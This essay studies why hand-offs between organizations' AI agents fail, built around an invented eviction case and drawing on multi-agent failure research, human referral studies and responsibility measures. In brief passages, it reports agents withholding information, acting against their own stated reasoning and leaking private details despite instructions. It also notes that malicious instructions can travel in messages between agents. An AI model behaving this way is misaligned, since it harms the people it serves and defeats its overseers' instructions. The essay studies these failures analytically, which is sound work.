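Poor communication is only one way that groups of agents fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work in seven popular software frameworks. They read 150 of these records closely and from them identified 14 types of failure in three categories. The categories are system design (problems with how developers set up the agents and their tasks), inter-agent misalignment (breakdowns between agents), and task verification (missing or faulty checks on the result).

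According to Reid and colleagues' summary, misalignment accounted for roughly a third of failures. It includes withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, drifting away from the task, and acting against one's own stated reasoning. The other two-thirds were failures of design and verification, so better briefs alone would not prevent most failures. The tenant's case has elements of all three. B's designers assumed that briefs would be complete, A omitted the deadline and B didn't ask about it, and nobody checked the appointment against the court papers.

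These shares depend on what the categories cover. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and 63% were of types not found in Cemri and colleagues' list. That list is more detailed on coordination between agents, so "one in three" may overstate the role of communication in working software as a whole.

More recent tests have focused on the receiving agent. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models 739 synthetic tasks that another agent had left unfinished. Each model received either the last part of the earlier transcript or a structured record of the same length, which listed the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. All six models met every requirement in a larger share of tasks when given the structured record, with gains of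 7 to 12 percentage points.

Even so, the best of them, GPT-5.4, met every requirement in only 52.1% of tasks with the structured record and 57.9% with the full history. Its average score with the structured record was much higher, at 92.8%, because that score gives credit for each requirement separately. A brief that includes nine out of ten facts but omits the deadline is of little use to the tenant.

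### What happens over many steps

The earlier calculation for three organizations gets worse as a chain grows. With five independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so about 23% of requests go wrong somewhere. Over 20 steps the chance of a clean run falls to about 36%.

Independence is a poor assumption here too, because earlier steps strongly affect later ones. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given what happened before it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in debates between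 open-weight models. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as a matched baseline to later ignore a tool's result.

Different models can also make the same errors. Reid and colleagues report that when two language models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Whatever led A to overlook the deadline may therefore lead B to overlook it too, which makes B a weaker backup than one would expect from its error rate alone.

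A chain can also do better than the figure of 0.77 suggests, because that figure treats every error as fatal. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates they sampled, and the failed debates differed mostly in that the agents did not recover. The error rate can also change from step to step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent's error rate as depending on how much material it has in its working context. Passing the work to a fresh agent clears that material but adds a loss of its own, so splitting a task can either help or hurt. The simple multiplication is a useful warning that 95% per step is not good enough, but it is not a useful forecast for a particular chain.

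#### Summaries of summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss along a chain directly, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length could hold all the rules. The games' designer had stated them within the same limit, and agents that received the designer's note nearly always won.

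All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history. For four of the six, the eighth agent performed about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

Liu then varied the setup to find the cause. When each new agent received the complete record instead of a note, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When the writer of each note could read the complete record, but the next agent still received only 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the games where they had lost most. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each summary from the previous one. Giving the writer more elaborate instructions made little difference. If a rule was missing from one note, the next note included it only about 15% of the time.

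Salle and colleagues saw the same pattern in a programming test with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

The tenant's deadline is an easier case than Liu's games, because A only had to copy a date from the court papers, not work out a hidden rule. But the same remedy applies, and C should receive A's original statement of the deadline, not B's summary of it. Having the court papers would be safer for C, but sending them to every organization in the chain would expose a lot of private information. Telling the agents to be discreet isn't a reliable safeguard, since Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models leaked private details in roughly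 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit privacy instructions. A reasonable compromise is to pass on the few binding facts word for word and let the tenant decide who sees the papers.

### The tenant's brief, rewritten

A's original brief read: "Tenant facing eviction, behind on rent. Please check her benefits and arrange legal advice." With Sun and colleagues' four fields, A could add the following:

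| Field | What A writes |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not book an ordinary appointment or close this task until the condition below is met. |
| Prerequisite | C confirms a legal appointment that leaves time to prepare her reply. The court must receive the reply by 4 p.m. on June 19, 2026. |
| Responsible authority | C's duty adviser decides whether the appointment is early enough. Only the court can extend the deadline. |
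| Fallback | If C has no suitable appointment, tell the tenant and A the same day, and send her the court's reply form so she can file it herself. |

B's benefits check stays the same, but B now has a reason to ask C for an urgent slot. If C has none, the tenant finds out while she can still act. Even if B ignores the table, the tenant has the date in her own copy.

Like a clinical handover checklist, the fields need a way to show that something has not happened yet. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) includes a template with a heading for approvals, where an agent must record what it requested and the exact answer it received, or "none". If B's message to C included "Urgent appointment confirmed: none", C could not mistake a request for a confirmation.

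However, A cannot make B pass the table on intact. B's engineers may even have a good reason to alter it, because incoming text can contain malicious instructions, and one defense that Reid and colleagues suggest is a separate layer that rephrases messages between agents. But rephrasing can also change "must" to "maybe". A and B could avoid this by agreeing to send the four fields separately from the free text, in a form that B's software checks and copies to C unchanged.

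## What social services and health care show about people who are referred onward

Even if the brief is perfect, the tenant still needs C to have an adviser free before June 19. Hospitals, helplines and welfare agencies have referred people to one another for decades, and some have counted how many of those people got help. Hand-offs between companies' AI agents are too new to have a comparable record, so these human referrals are the best available guide to what happens after a brief arrives.

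A referral has six stages. Someone identifies a person's need, the person accepts help, the sender makes the referral, the person and the receiving organization make contact, the organization provides a service, and the service meets the need. B's task counts as completed at the third stage, when B books the appointment with C. The tenant gets through the first five stages, but the service does not meet her need, and she loses her $9,000.

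### Where people drop out

The fullest count comes from Accountable Health Communities, a model launched in 2017 by the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, public insurance programs mainly for older people and people on low incomes. Local organizations asked patients about housing, food, transportation, utilities and violence. Patients qualified for a navigator if they had at least one of these needs and had visited an emergency department at least twice in the past year. The navigator referred them to community services and followed up for up to 12 months.

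Beil, Bevc and colleagues (2024), in *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Third Evaluation Report*, tracked the model to April 2023. The local organizations screened 1,114,099 people, of whom 37% had a need and 18% qualified for a navigator. Out of every 100 people offered one, the evaluators' percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Offered a navigator | 100 |
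| Accepted | 79 |
| Received the navigator's help | 77 |
| Connected with a service or had a need resolved | 39 |
| Had at least one need resolved | 31 |
| Had every need resolved | 22 |

Half the people who worked with a navigator therefore never connected with a service. Most of them had lost touch with the navigator. Navigators closed 30% of cases after three failed attempts at contact, and in more than half of those cases the person had already completed an action plan. In another 5% of cases, the navigator could not find a service to send the person to.

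People who phone for help are easier to keep track of, but many reach a service without getting help from it. The US helpline 211 directs callers to local services. In *Getting Help from 2-1-1*, Boyum, Kreuter and colleagues (2016) followed a random sample of 1,235 callers in Missouri. A month after the call, 91% had tried at least one of the services they heard about and 82% had reached one, but only 36% had received help. That share ranged from 67% for food to 17% for housing. The odds of reporting the problem solved were three times as high for callers who received help as for those who didn't.

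Many referrals to medical specialists fail before anyone sets an appointment date. *Closing the Referral Loop* (Patel, Schettini and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 103,737 attempts to schedule patients with specialists in one large health system. Of these attempts, 38.9% had no appointment date on record, and only 34.8% ended in a documented visit. Among those with a date, about 57% had a completed visit on record. Some of the other patients may have seen a specialist without the system recording it.

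Smaller studies show people dropping out at other points in the referral process. In *Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair through integration of clinical practice*, 690 helpline callers qualified for a health referral and 265 accepted one. New York police referred 148 people to a state overdose team in its pilot year, according to *How post overdose response efforts can address social determinants of health*. The team reached 53 of them, and 29 accepted services. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study in which 41.9% of crisis-line callers followed through on a referral to health care. The rate was 59.6% among callers with insurance and 35.6% among those without.

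These studies define success differently, so their percentages can't be ranked. But they do show that the stage where the most people drop out varies by service, so a sender that improves its briefs or reminders may be working on a stage where it loses few people.

### Why they drop out

Missouri callers who got no help most often said the reason was that the agency lacked funding, according to Brown School's *Study shows gaps in system for addressing social needs* (2016). Patients in Accountable Health Communities described long waits for housing, and some learned only after applying that their age, income or criminal record disqualified them. One patient had a utility shut-off notice but too much income to qualify for help with the bill.

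Kreuter, Garg and Thompson, in *Assessing the capacity of local social services agencies to respond to referrals*, examined 711,613 requests to the 211 helpline in seven states during 2018 to find those where the helpline had nowhere to send the caller because local services lacked capacity. They concluded that asking patients about their needs and then referring them suits some needs but not others.

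An agency that can't help often sends the person to another, which may require its own application. Staff in Accountable Health Communities complained of these referral chains. Patients described confusing forms and demands for doctors' notes. A Spanish speaker who emailed and phoned one service never received the information needed to apply, and gave up. Transportation was also an obstacle, because programs could often arrange a ride to a medical appointment but not to a food pantry or a housing office.

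Directories also go out of date quickly. The model required its participants to update their lists of local services at least every six months, and navigators still found it hard to keep up. An agent card has the same weakness, because B's card describes what B does but has no standard field for whether B can take anyone this week.

Often the sender never learns that a referral has failed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* cites studies in which specialists sent no feedback on 15% to 45% of referrals. Doctors interviewed for a study covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Data-Sharing Limitations Hamper Referral Loop Closure* (2024) blamed record systems that cannot exchange information and continued reliance on fax machines and on patients to carry their own paperwork. Unless someone is responsible for checking, the referring doctor cannot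 tell whether a patient got well or never arrived.

Senders that report their work by counting referrals also have little reason to ask what happened to the people they referred. United Way's *The Facts About 211* counts six million housing referrals by the helpline in 2025, including referrals to legal aid to fight eviction. That total is a good measure of demand, but it doesn't show how many callers found help. Judging by the Missouri figure of 17%, that number could be far smaller.

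### The Victoria Climbié inquiry

A public inquiry can question staff and read all their files, so it can show what each organization believed the others were doing, which statistics can't. Victoria Climbié was a young girl whose great-aunt brought her to England, where her parents hoped she would get a better education. She died in London on February 25, 2000, and a court convicted the great-aunt and the man they lived with of her murder.

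The British government appointed Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, to find out why nobody had protected Victoria Climbié. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) lists the organizations that had known of her in the ten months before her death: three housing authorities, four social services departments, two police child protection teams, two hospitals, and a specialist center managed by the children's charity NSPCC. By the end of those months, they knew little more about her than they had at the first referral. The inquiry's lawyer counted 12 occasions when one of them could have intervened successfully, and more emerged from the evidence.

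#### From the hospital to social services

Doctors at the first hospital that saw Victoria Climbie initially suspected deliberate harm, but a consultant diagnosed scabies. Another doctor noted that there were "no child protection issues", and the referral letter to social services repeated the phrase, according to Community Care's *analysis of the 12 missed opportunities in Victoria Climbie's case*. The consultant assumed that social services would look into Victoria's schooling and childminding, but a social worker in Haringey, the London borough that later took on the case, read the hospital's material as meaning that no concerns remained. The social worker's manager agreed without consulting the case file.

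Laming held both sides responsible for such misunderstandings. The agency that passes on information must make sure it is clear, and the recipient should ask about anything uncertain. By that standard, A and B both failed the tenant, and neither could use the other's failure as an excuse.

#### From social services to the family center

A Haringey manager wanted someone to visit the place where Victoria was living. The health visiting service replied that this was a job for the school nurse, but Victoria was not in school. The manager tried the environmental health service next, and then the NSPCC-managed center, which accepted the referral but warned that an assessment could take two months.

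Community Care reported that the center then delayed allocating the referral for a week because of "family activity events". It also reported that the inquiry received two versions of a record dated August 23, 1999, one stamped "no further action" and the other "accepted for on-going service", so it was unclear from the documents whether the center had taken responsibility for her. The charity's chief executive denied any attempt to alter records and apologized for the failure to act promptly.

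#### Closing the case

By November 1999, Haringey's staff had about 30 unfinished steps on Victoria's case. Over the next four months they wrote one letter, made a few phone calls and visited the apartment three times without finding anyone at home. They assumed the family had moved away, but didn't check with the neighbors, the health services or the authorities in France, where the great-aunt might have returned. Haringey formally closed the case on the day Victoria died. Laming commented that closing a case should be "the result of a job well done", not of a wish to have one less case to worry about.

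Laming blamed senior managers more than front-line staff. Some managers argued that no one had told them what was happening, the excuse of ignorance that Thompson discusses. Laming replied that finding out was their job, and called for a clear line of accountability from top to bottom.

Laming considered merging the services into a national child protection agency but rejected this because protecting children needs several professions, and a merged team might blur who does what. Instead, each agency would keep its own duties, and social services would maintain a chronology of every case, with information from the others. Organizations that run a chain of AI agents could use the same arrangement, with one keeping the combined record and each remaining responsible for its own work. They would have to agree to it among themselves.

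The inquiry has limits as evidence about hand-offs. It examined one extreme case, in which the adults had strong reasons to hide what they were doing. Much of the failure also happened inside Haringey, and better communication between agencies would not have fixed that part. For example, one planning meeting there went ahead without the case file, although the file was in the next room.

### What happened when services tried to do better

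One remedy is a warm hand-off, in which the sender puts the person in direct contact with the receiver and stays until the receiver takes over. *Getting to the Warm Hand-Off* tracked 349 referrals by home visitors, who support families in their own homes. Only 72 (21%) led to a connection with the service. Visitors gave some of their most intensive help with referrals for housing and child care, but these had the lowest success rates, at 13% and 10%. Referrals for food and maternal health services needed only moderate effort, and about 30% succeeded. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the extra effort helped, but it does suggest that effort alone cannot overcome a shortage of services.

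#### Named helpers

One track of Accountable Health Communities tested named helpers in a large randomized trial. Some patients received a tailored list of services and the offer of a navigator, while others received only the list. About six months later, the evaluators surveyed 9,598 of them. In each group, 30% had resolved all their original needs, and similar proportions had used community services. Restricting the comparison to people who accepted a navigator did not change the results.

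A second track added advisory boards and other efforts to match local services to local needs. In this track, 26% of patients resolved all their needs, compared with 27% of a statistically matched group who had received only the list. The surveys ran from January 2020 to January 2022, so the pandemic affected both groups' access to services.

The navigators recorded that 40% of the people they worked with resolved at least one need. Without the control group, the navigators would have seemed responsible for that result, though many of those people would probably have resolved a need with only a list. A company that follows up every hand-off and publishes its success rate could likewise take credit for problems that people would have resolved with less help.

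But Beil, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Final Report*, found that patients offered a navigator had lower health care spending than those who received only the list. Across both tracks, the model saved more than $200 million after its costs. The evaluators suggest that patients came to trust their navigators, who also reminded them of medical appointments and sometimes solved part of a problem. These explanations came after the results, so they remain guesses. If reminders do account for some of the benefit, A might help the tenant by reminding her of the court date, even if no charity had room for her.

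Another null result comes from dementia care, where a review of earlier reviews found, with high certainty, that case management did not reduce hospital admissions (cited in Medda and Gong, 2026, *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*).

#### Reporting back to the sender

In a closed-loop referral, the sender learns the outcome. With one, A would have learned about the tenant's loss, and its staff could have corrected the next brief. It would have helped the tenant herself only if the report came in time to act and someone at A was responsible for acting on it.

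The software can also become one more way to count referrals. *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning* describes a closed-loop electronic system for referring patients between clinics. Documented referrals rose from about one a week to 853, which met two of the project's aims. Clinics had barely used the previous system, so much of the increase probably came from recording referrals that were already happening. More complete records are useful, but the count doesn't show whether more patients saw the right doctor.

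#### Structured handover inside hospitals

Standardizing the brief has had better results. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a method called I-PASS among trainee doctors at nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the essentials back. The program also included training and observation of handovers.

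The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. The drop in errors was significant at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. But the rate of unpreventable harm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the results improved because the later patients were healthier.

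All of this took place inside hospitals, where the next doctor was already on duty and worked for the same organization. I-PASS is good evidence that a structured brief prevents mistakes, but it can't show that the method would get someone accepted by an outside charity. The last step is the most promising for AI agents. If B had to repeat the tenant's case back to A, with a line for court dates, A would have another chance to notice that the line was blank.

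### Keeping the case until someone accepts it

Medda and Gong propose a stricter rule for software agents that coordinate dementia care at home. Under this rule, the sender remains responsible unless the receiver has accepted the transfer and the remaining obligation can still be traced. Until both conditions are met, the system keeps the task open with a named owner and a deadline. It does not treat a delivered message as acceptance, or an accepted task as solved.

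Suppose a medication device records no dose at the scheduled time. An agent may send a reminder if the care plan allows it, but it can't conclude that the patient missed the dose, because the device may be faulty. If a caregiver agrees to check, the caregiver then owns that task. If nobody answers, the agent tries an approved alternative and keeps the task open.

Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted situations, such as an unavailable service, a withdrawn consent and a duplicate alert. The full system handled all 18 correctly. A simple event-triggered version handled two, and a version without memory or enforced rules handled one. When the researchers removed only the part that tracks unfinished tasks, the system handled 12 correctly and lost all six of the obligations it should have kept.

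The test used simulated tools and no patients. Medda and Gong also derived both the test situations and the design from the same requirements, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software does what they intended. Whether it would help patients is still unknown.

The rule would work for the tenant only if the task were defined by the outcome she needs. If A asks B to "check her benefits and arrange legal advice", B can accept, book the late appointment and properly close the task. If the task is "the court receives her reply by June 19", it stays open after the booking. B would then have to get C to accept that obligation or return it to A, and each of them would see the deadline.

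### What an agent could change, and what it could not

Software could keep in touch with many more people than a navigator with a full caseload. In Accountable Health Communities, 40 of every 100 people who worked with a navigator resolved a need and 30 lost touch. If those 30 had stayed in contact and done as well as the other 70, the total would have been

40 ÷ 70 ≈ 57%

That estimate is optimistic. People who stop answering may have harder problems, or may have already solved them. In the randomized comparison, the navigators' follow-up did not lead to more resolved needs. An agent can send a message at any hour, but the person still has to read it and want the help.

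It also cannot create an appointment. Suppose 100 tenants with court dates need C in the same week and C has 20 urgent slots. If five tenants with slots would otherwise miss their appointments, good reminders might get them to attend. Beyond that, better agents change only who gets the 20 slots. Tenants whose agents respond fastest might take them all. C might also have more work if every agent applied to several charities at once.

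It would be more useful for A's agent to find out early that C has no room. The agent could ask C about urgent slots before sending the tenant to B, and again the next morning. If the answer was a firm no, A could turn to the fallback in its brief while the tenant still had time to file. This depends on C publishing its availability or answering such questions, which small charities may not have the staff or software to do.

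Some of what navigators did may be hard for software to copy. Many had lived through problems similar to their clients', and the evaluators thought this helped build trust. A could test whether people would trust an agent in the same way, and how much its hand-offs help. It could randomly offer users without urgent deadlines either a list of services or a full hand-off, then ask both groups six months later whether they had solved their problem.

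## Working out which organization caused the harm

Suppose the tenant complains ten weeks after A transferred her to B. An investigator has to reconstruct what the three agents did and then judge how much each organization contributed to the $9,000 loss. Gaps in the records make the reconstruction difficult. The judgment would be difficult even with perfect records, because it depends on what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently.

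### Why the records don't join up

Each organization keeps its own records under its own rules. In the invented case, they might look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Conversation number | Task number | Booking reference |
| Contents | Her messages, the court papers and the brief | The brief, the benefits check and the request to C | B's request and the appointment |
| Kept for | 30 days | 90 days | Six years |
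| Confidential | Its agent's instructions | Its agent's instructions and methods | Anything she told its legal advisers |

Each of these practices is defensible. But after ten weeks, A has deleted the only record showing that its agent had received the court papers. Only B's log connects A's brief to C's appointment, and B will delete it in another 20 days. A may have saved B's task number somewhere else, but B never gave A the booking reference. If B left the tenant's name out of its log to protect her privacy, the investigator might have to match B's record to C's by time alone.

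Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organizations have interacted and nobody can join their records. One reason is that organizations cannot see into each other's systems. Another is that each agent's working context holds only part of the planning behind the outcome, so no single log would be enough to explain it. They think organizations that share a governance framework can repair the chain, for instance with common identities and a tamper-evident log. In an open environment, an organization may not even know who runs the other agent.

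Attribution can also fail inside one organization, when an investigator can identify the agent at fault but not the principal it was acting for. According to Reid and colleagues, this happens when several principals share one account, or when an agent serves many principals and doesn't record which one each task was for. If B checks benefits for a dozen housing charities through a single account, an investigator could learn from its log that the agent never asked about court dates, but not whose instructions it was following.

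### How well models can trace a failure

Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could work out from a log which agent caused a failure and at which step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and engineers built the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Magentic-One supplied 58 of the failures. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers.

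The experts counted an error as decisive if the task would have succeeded had that error been corrected and every later step gone right. If several errors qualified, they chose the earliest. In the tenant's case, A's omission was decisive. B's failure to ask was also decisive, provided that C would then have done its part, but the experts would have named A because its error came first.

GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, accuracy fell close to zero. The results were more useful in aggregate, because each method correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A referral network that reviewed hundreds of failures might therefore learn which member needs attention, even if it could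 not settle the tenant's case.

Later methods trace how information moves between steps before they choose a culprit. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, map which steps relied on which earlier results, and then follow suspected errors in both directions. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine individual hand-offs between steps. Their results on Who&When are as follows:

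| Study | Systems | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Built by hand | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Built by algorithm | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Built by hand | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Built by algorithm | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The studies used different models and conditions, so small differences between their results mean little. But the improvement since 2025 is large, and newer models don't explain all of it. When Deng and colleagues had the same recent model simply read the whole log, it found the right step in only 17.9% of cases. Even their full method identifies the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time, so its results are a poor basis for making anyone pay for the harm.

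#### Checking what the receiver did with the message

Guo and colleagues' approach, BLADE, is the closest to the problem of hand-offs between organizations. In one of their examples, a program correctly reports that the two farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the mistake. A map of the information flow would connect these steps without showing which one went wrong. So BLADE compares what each agent received with what it did, and labels the result as a new error, an inherited error or a repair.

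Adding these comparisons improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while the map alone had mixed effects. The labels are much better at locating planted errors than natural ones. In Magentic-One runs with a planted error, 59.5% of the steps that BLADE flagged as new errors were decisive, compared with 11.9% in Who&When's natural failures.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also relies on hand-offs. Its method starts from the final result and works backward through the messages that led to it, so the model doesn't have to read everything in detail. The paper tests the method on logs averaging 156 steps and on Who&When. Both methods need evidence of what the sender wrote and what the receiver did with it. In the tenant's chain, those two pieces of evidence belong to different organizations.

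#### Planted errors and missing inputs

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. On 300 of the text-based runs, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time.

However, planted errors can leave traces that natural ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that read each step in isolation, so it could not compare steps. It still found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two of the benchmark's systems. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the scores of models trained on that system's answers fell by 31 to 99 percentage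 points. Untrained models lost no more than nine points, so they were probably not relying on this clue. Even so, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a method could identify which organization caused the harm in a real dispute.

Attribution also depends on what the logs record. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) noted that Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They then collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's inputs and instructions. A model that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

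An investigator at A would have even less evidence, because A's record stops at B, while a log of outputs covers every agent. The published scores therefore likely overstate what anyone could achieve across three organizations.

#### Two rules that can blame different agents

Chen and colleagues also use a different rule, blaming the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, they blame that agent instead. If B's job included asking about court dates, they would blame B for the tenant's loss, while Zhang and colleagues would blame A. A better model can't resolve this disagreement, because the two rules differ on how much each agent's assigned job matters.

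Both rules also single out one culprit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many datasets assume one clear root cause, and that some researchers consider labeling a single step ill-posed. The tenant's loss required at least two errors, so naming one step explains only part of it.

### How much each organization contributed

C had no reason to look for an urgent slot, so it is unclear whether it would have found one. In the following calculations, we assume that it would not have, because C's agent can offer only ordinary appointments. Each organization then made an error, meaning only that it did not do something that could have helped. A omitted the deadline, B did not ask about it, and C could not provide an urgent slot. As before, the tenant loses her money if A errs and at least one of B and C errs.

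#### The but-for test

Courts commonly begin with the but-for test, under which an error caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the error. A's error passes because correcting it alone would have prevented the tenant's loss. B's and C's errors fail because C would still have had no urgent slot if B had asked, and C still would not have known that she needed one if it had offered urgent slots.

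The test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that an investigator can tell what the others would have done. Its weakness is that B and C can each use the other's error as an excuse. If both excuses succeed, neither is held responsible for the missing backup, even though she would have filed in time if both had done their part.

#### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). To apply it to B, one counts how many other things would have to change before B's error made the difference between loss and no loss. If the smallest such number is k, then

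degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one winning vote became decisive, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

The outcome depends on A's error without any other change, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. The outcome would depend on whether B asked only if C had an urgent slot. That is one change, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, because an urgent slot would have saved her only if B had asked.

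These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. The measure also assumes that everyone agrees on the causal model. It gives every change equal weight, whether that means teaching B's agent to ask one more question or hiring advisers so that C can offer urgent appointments.

#### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group, and it can also divide a loss. One imagines the errors occurring one at a time and assigns the whole loss to the error that makes it certain. One then repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. Three errors have six possible orders:

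| Order of errors | Error that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B's |
| A, C, B | C's |
| B, A, C | A's |
| B, C, A | A's |
| C, A, B | A's |
| C, B, A | A's |

A's error completes the loss in four of the six orders, and B's and C's in one each. The shares are

A: 4/6 × $9,000 = $6,000
B: 1/6 × $9,000 = $1,500
C: 1/6 × $9,000 = $1,500

Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values always add up to the whole loss, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill. But the method averages over all six possible orders of the errors, treating each as equally likely, although the errors actually occurred in the order A, B, C. Using only that order would assign the entire $9,000 to B, because B's silence made the loss certain.

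#### When one error triggers another

All three calculations treat the errors as separate, but one agent's action can trigger another's. *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, observes that accountability becomes diffuse when this happens. Suppose C did have an urgent slot and would have offered it if B had mentioned a deadline. C's late booking would then result from B's silence, not from a separate error by C.

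Correcting B's error alone would now have saved the tenant. B therefore passes the but-for test, and its degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley shares change as well, because the loss now depends equally on A's error and B's:

| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| C had no urgent slot | $6,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| C had an urgent slot | $4,500 | $4,500 | $0 |

So $3,000 of B's share depends on C's calendar, which B cannot see.

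### Causal weight is not fault

None of these methods measures how badly anyone behaved. Under the original assumption, C's share is $1,500 whether it neglected to set aside urgent slots or gave them all to other tenants. B's share would be the same even if it had advertised that it checks every client's court dates. A judge or ombudsman would probably see those cases very differently.

Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for blame, which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible when it acted. Suppose C believed that 2% of its ordinary bookings concealed a deadline that both A and B had missed. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in those cases and zero in the rest, so its blame would be

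0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

This takes C's ignorance into account, but someone still has to decide whether C should have known more. Thompson raised the same question about officials who plead ignorance of common patterns of failure.

Judgments about fault also enter before the calculation, when someone decides whose errors to count. The tenant had the court papers and could have found the deadline in them. If the investigator counts her failure to do so as a fourth error, and treats it as necessary for the loss, the Shapley method assigns $3,750 each to her and A, and $750 each to B and C. The arithmetic is correct with or without the fourth error, so it cannot settle whether a person facing eviction should have a duty to double-check an agent that has read her papers.

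### Why nobody can simply rerun the case

Each calculation depends on what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to an earlier moment, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. To test the effect of A's omission, for example, an investigator would restore B's agent to the moment the brief arrived, add the deadline, and see what the agent did.

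Restoring that moment exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model to remove one source of variation. In all 24 cases, the restored copies behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was accurate. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

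With a real agent, the language model adds further variation. Many organizations use models that run on a supplier's servers, where exact replay may be impossible, and the supplier may have changed the model since the tenant's case. Reid and colleagues note that repeated runs from the same state can end differently. The agent's saved reasoning is not a reliable substitute for replay, because it may not match the strategy the model followed.

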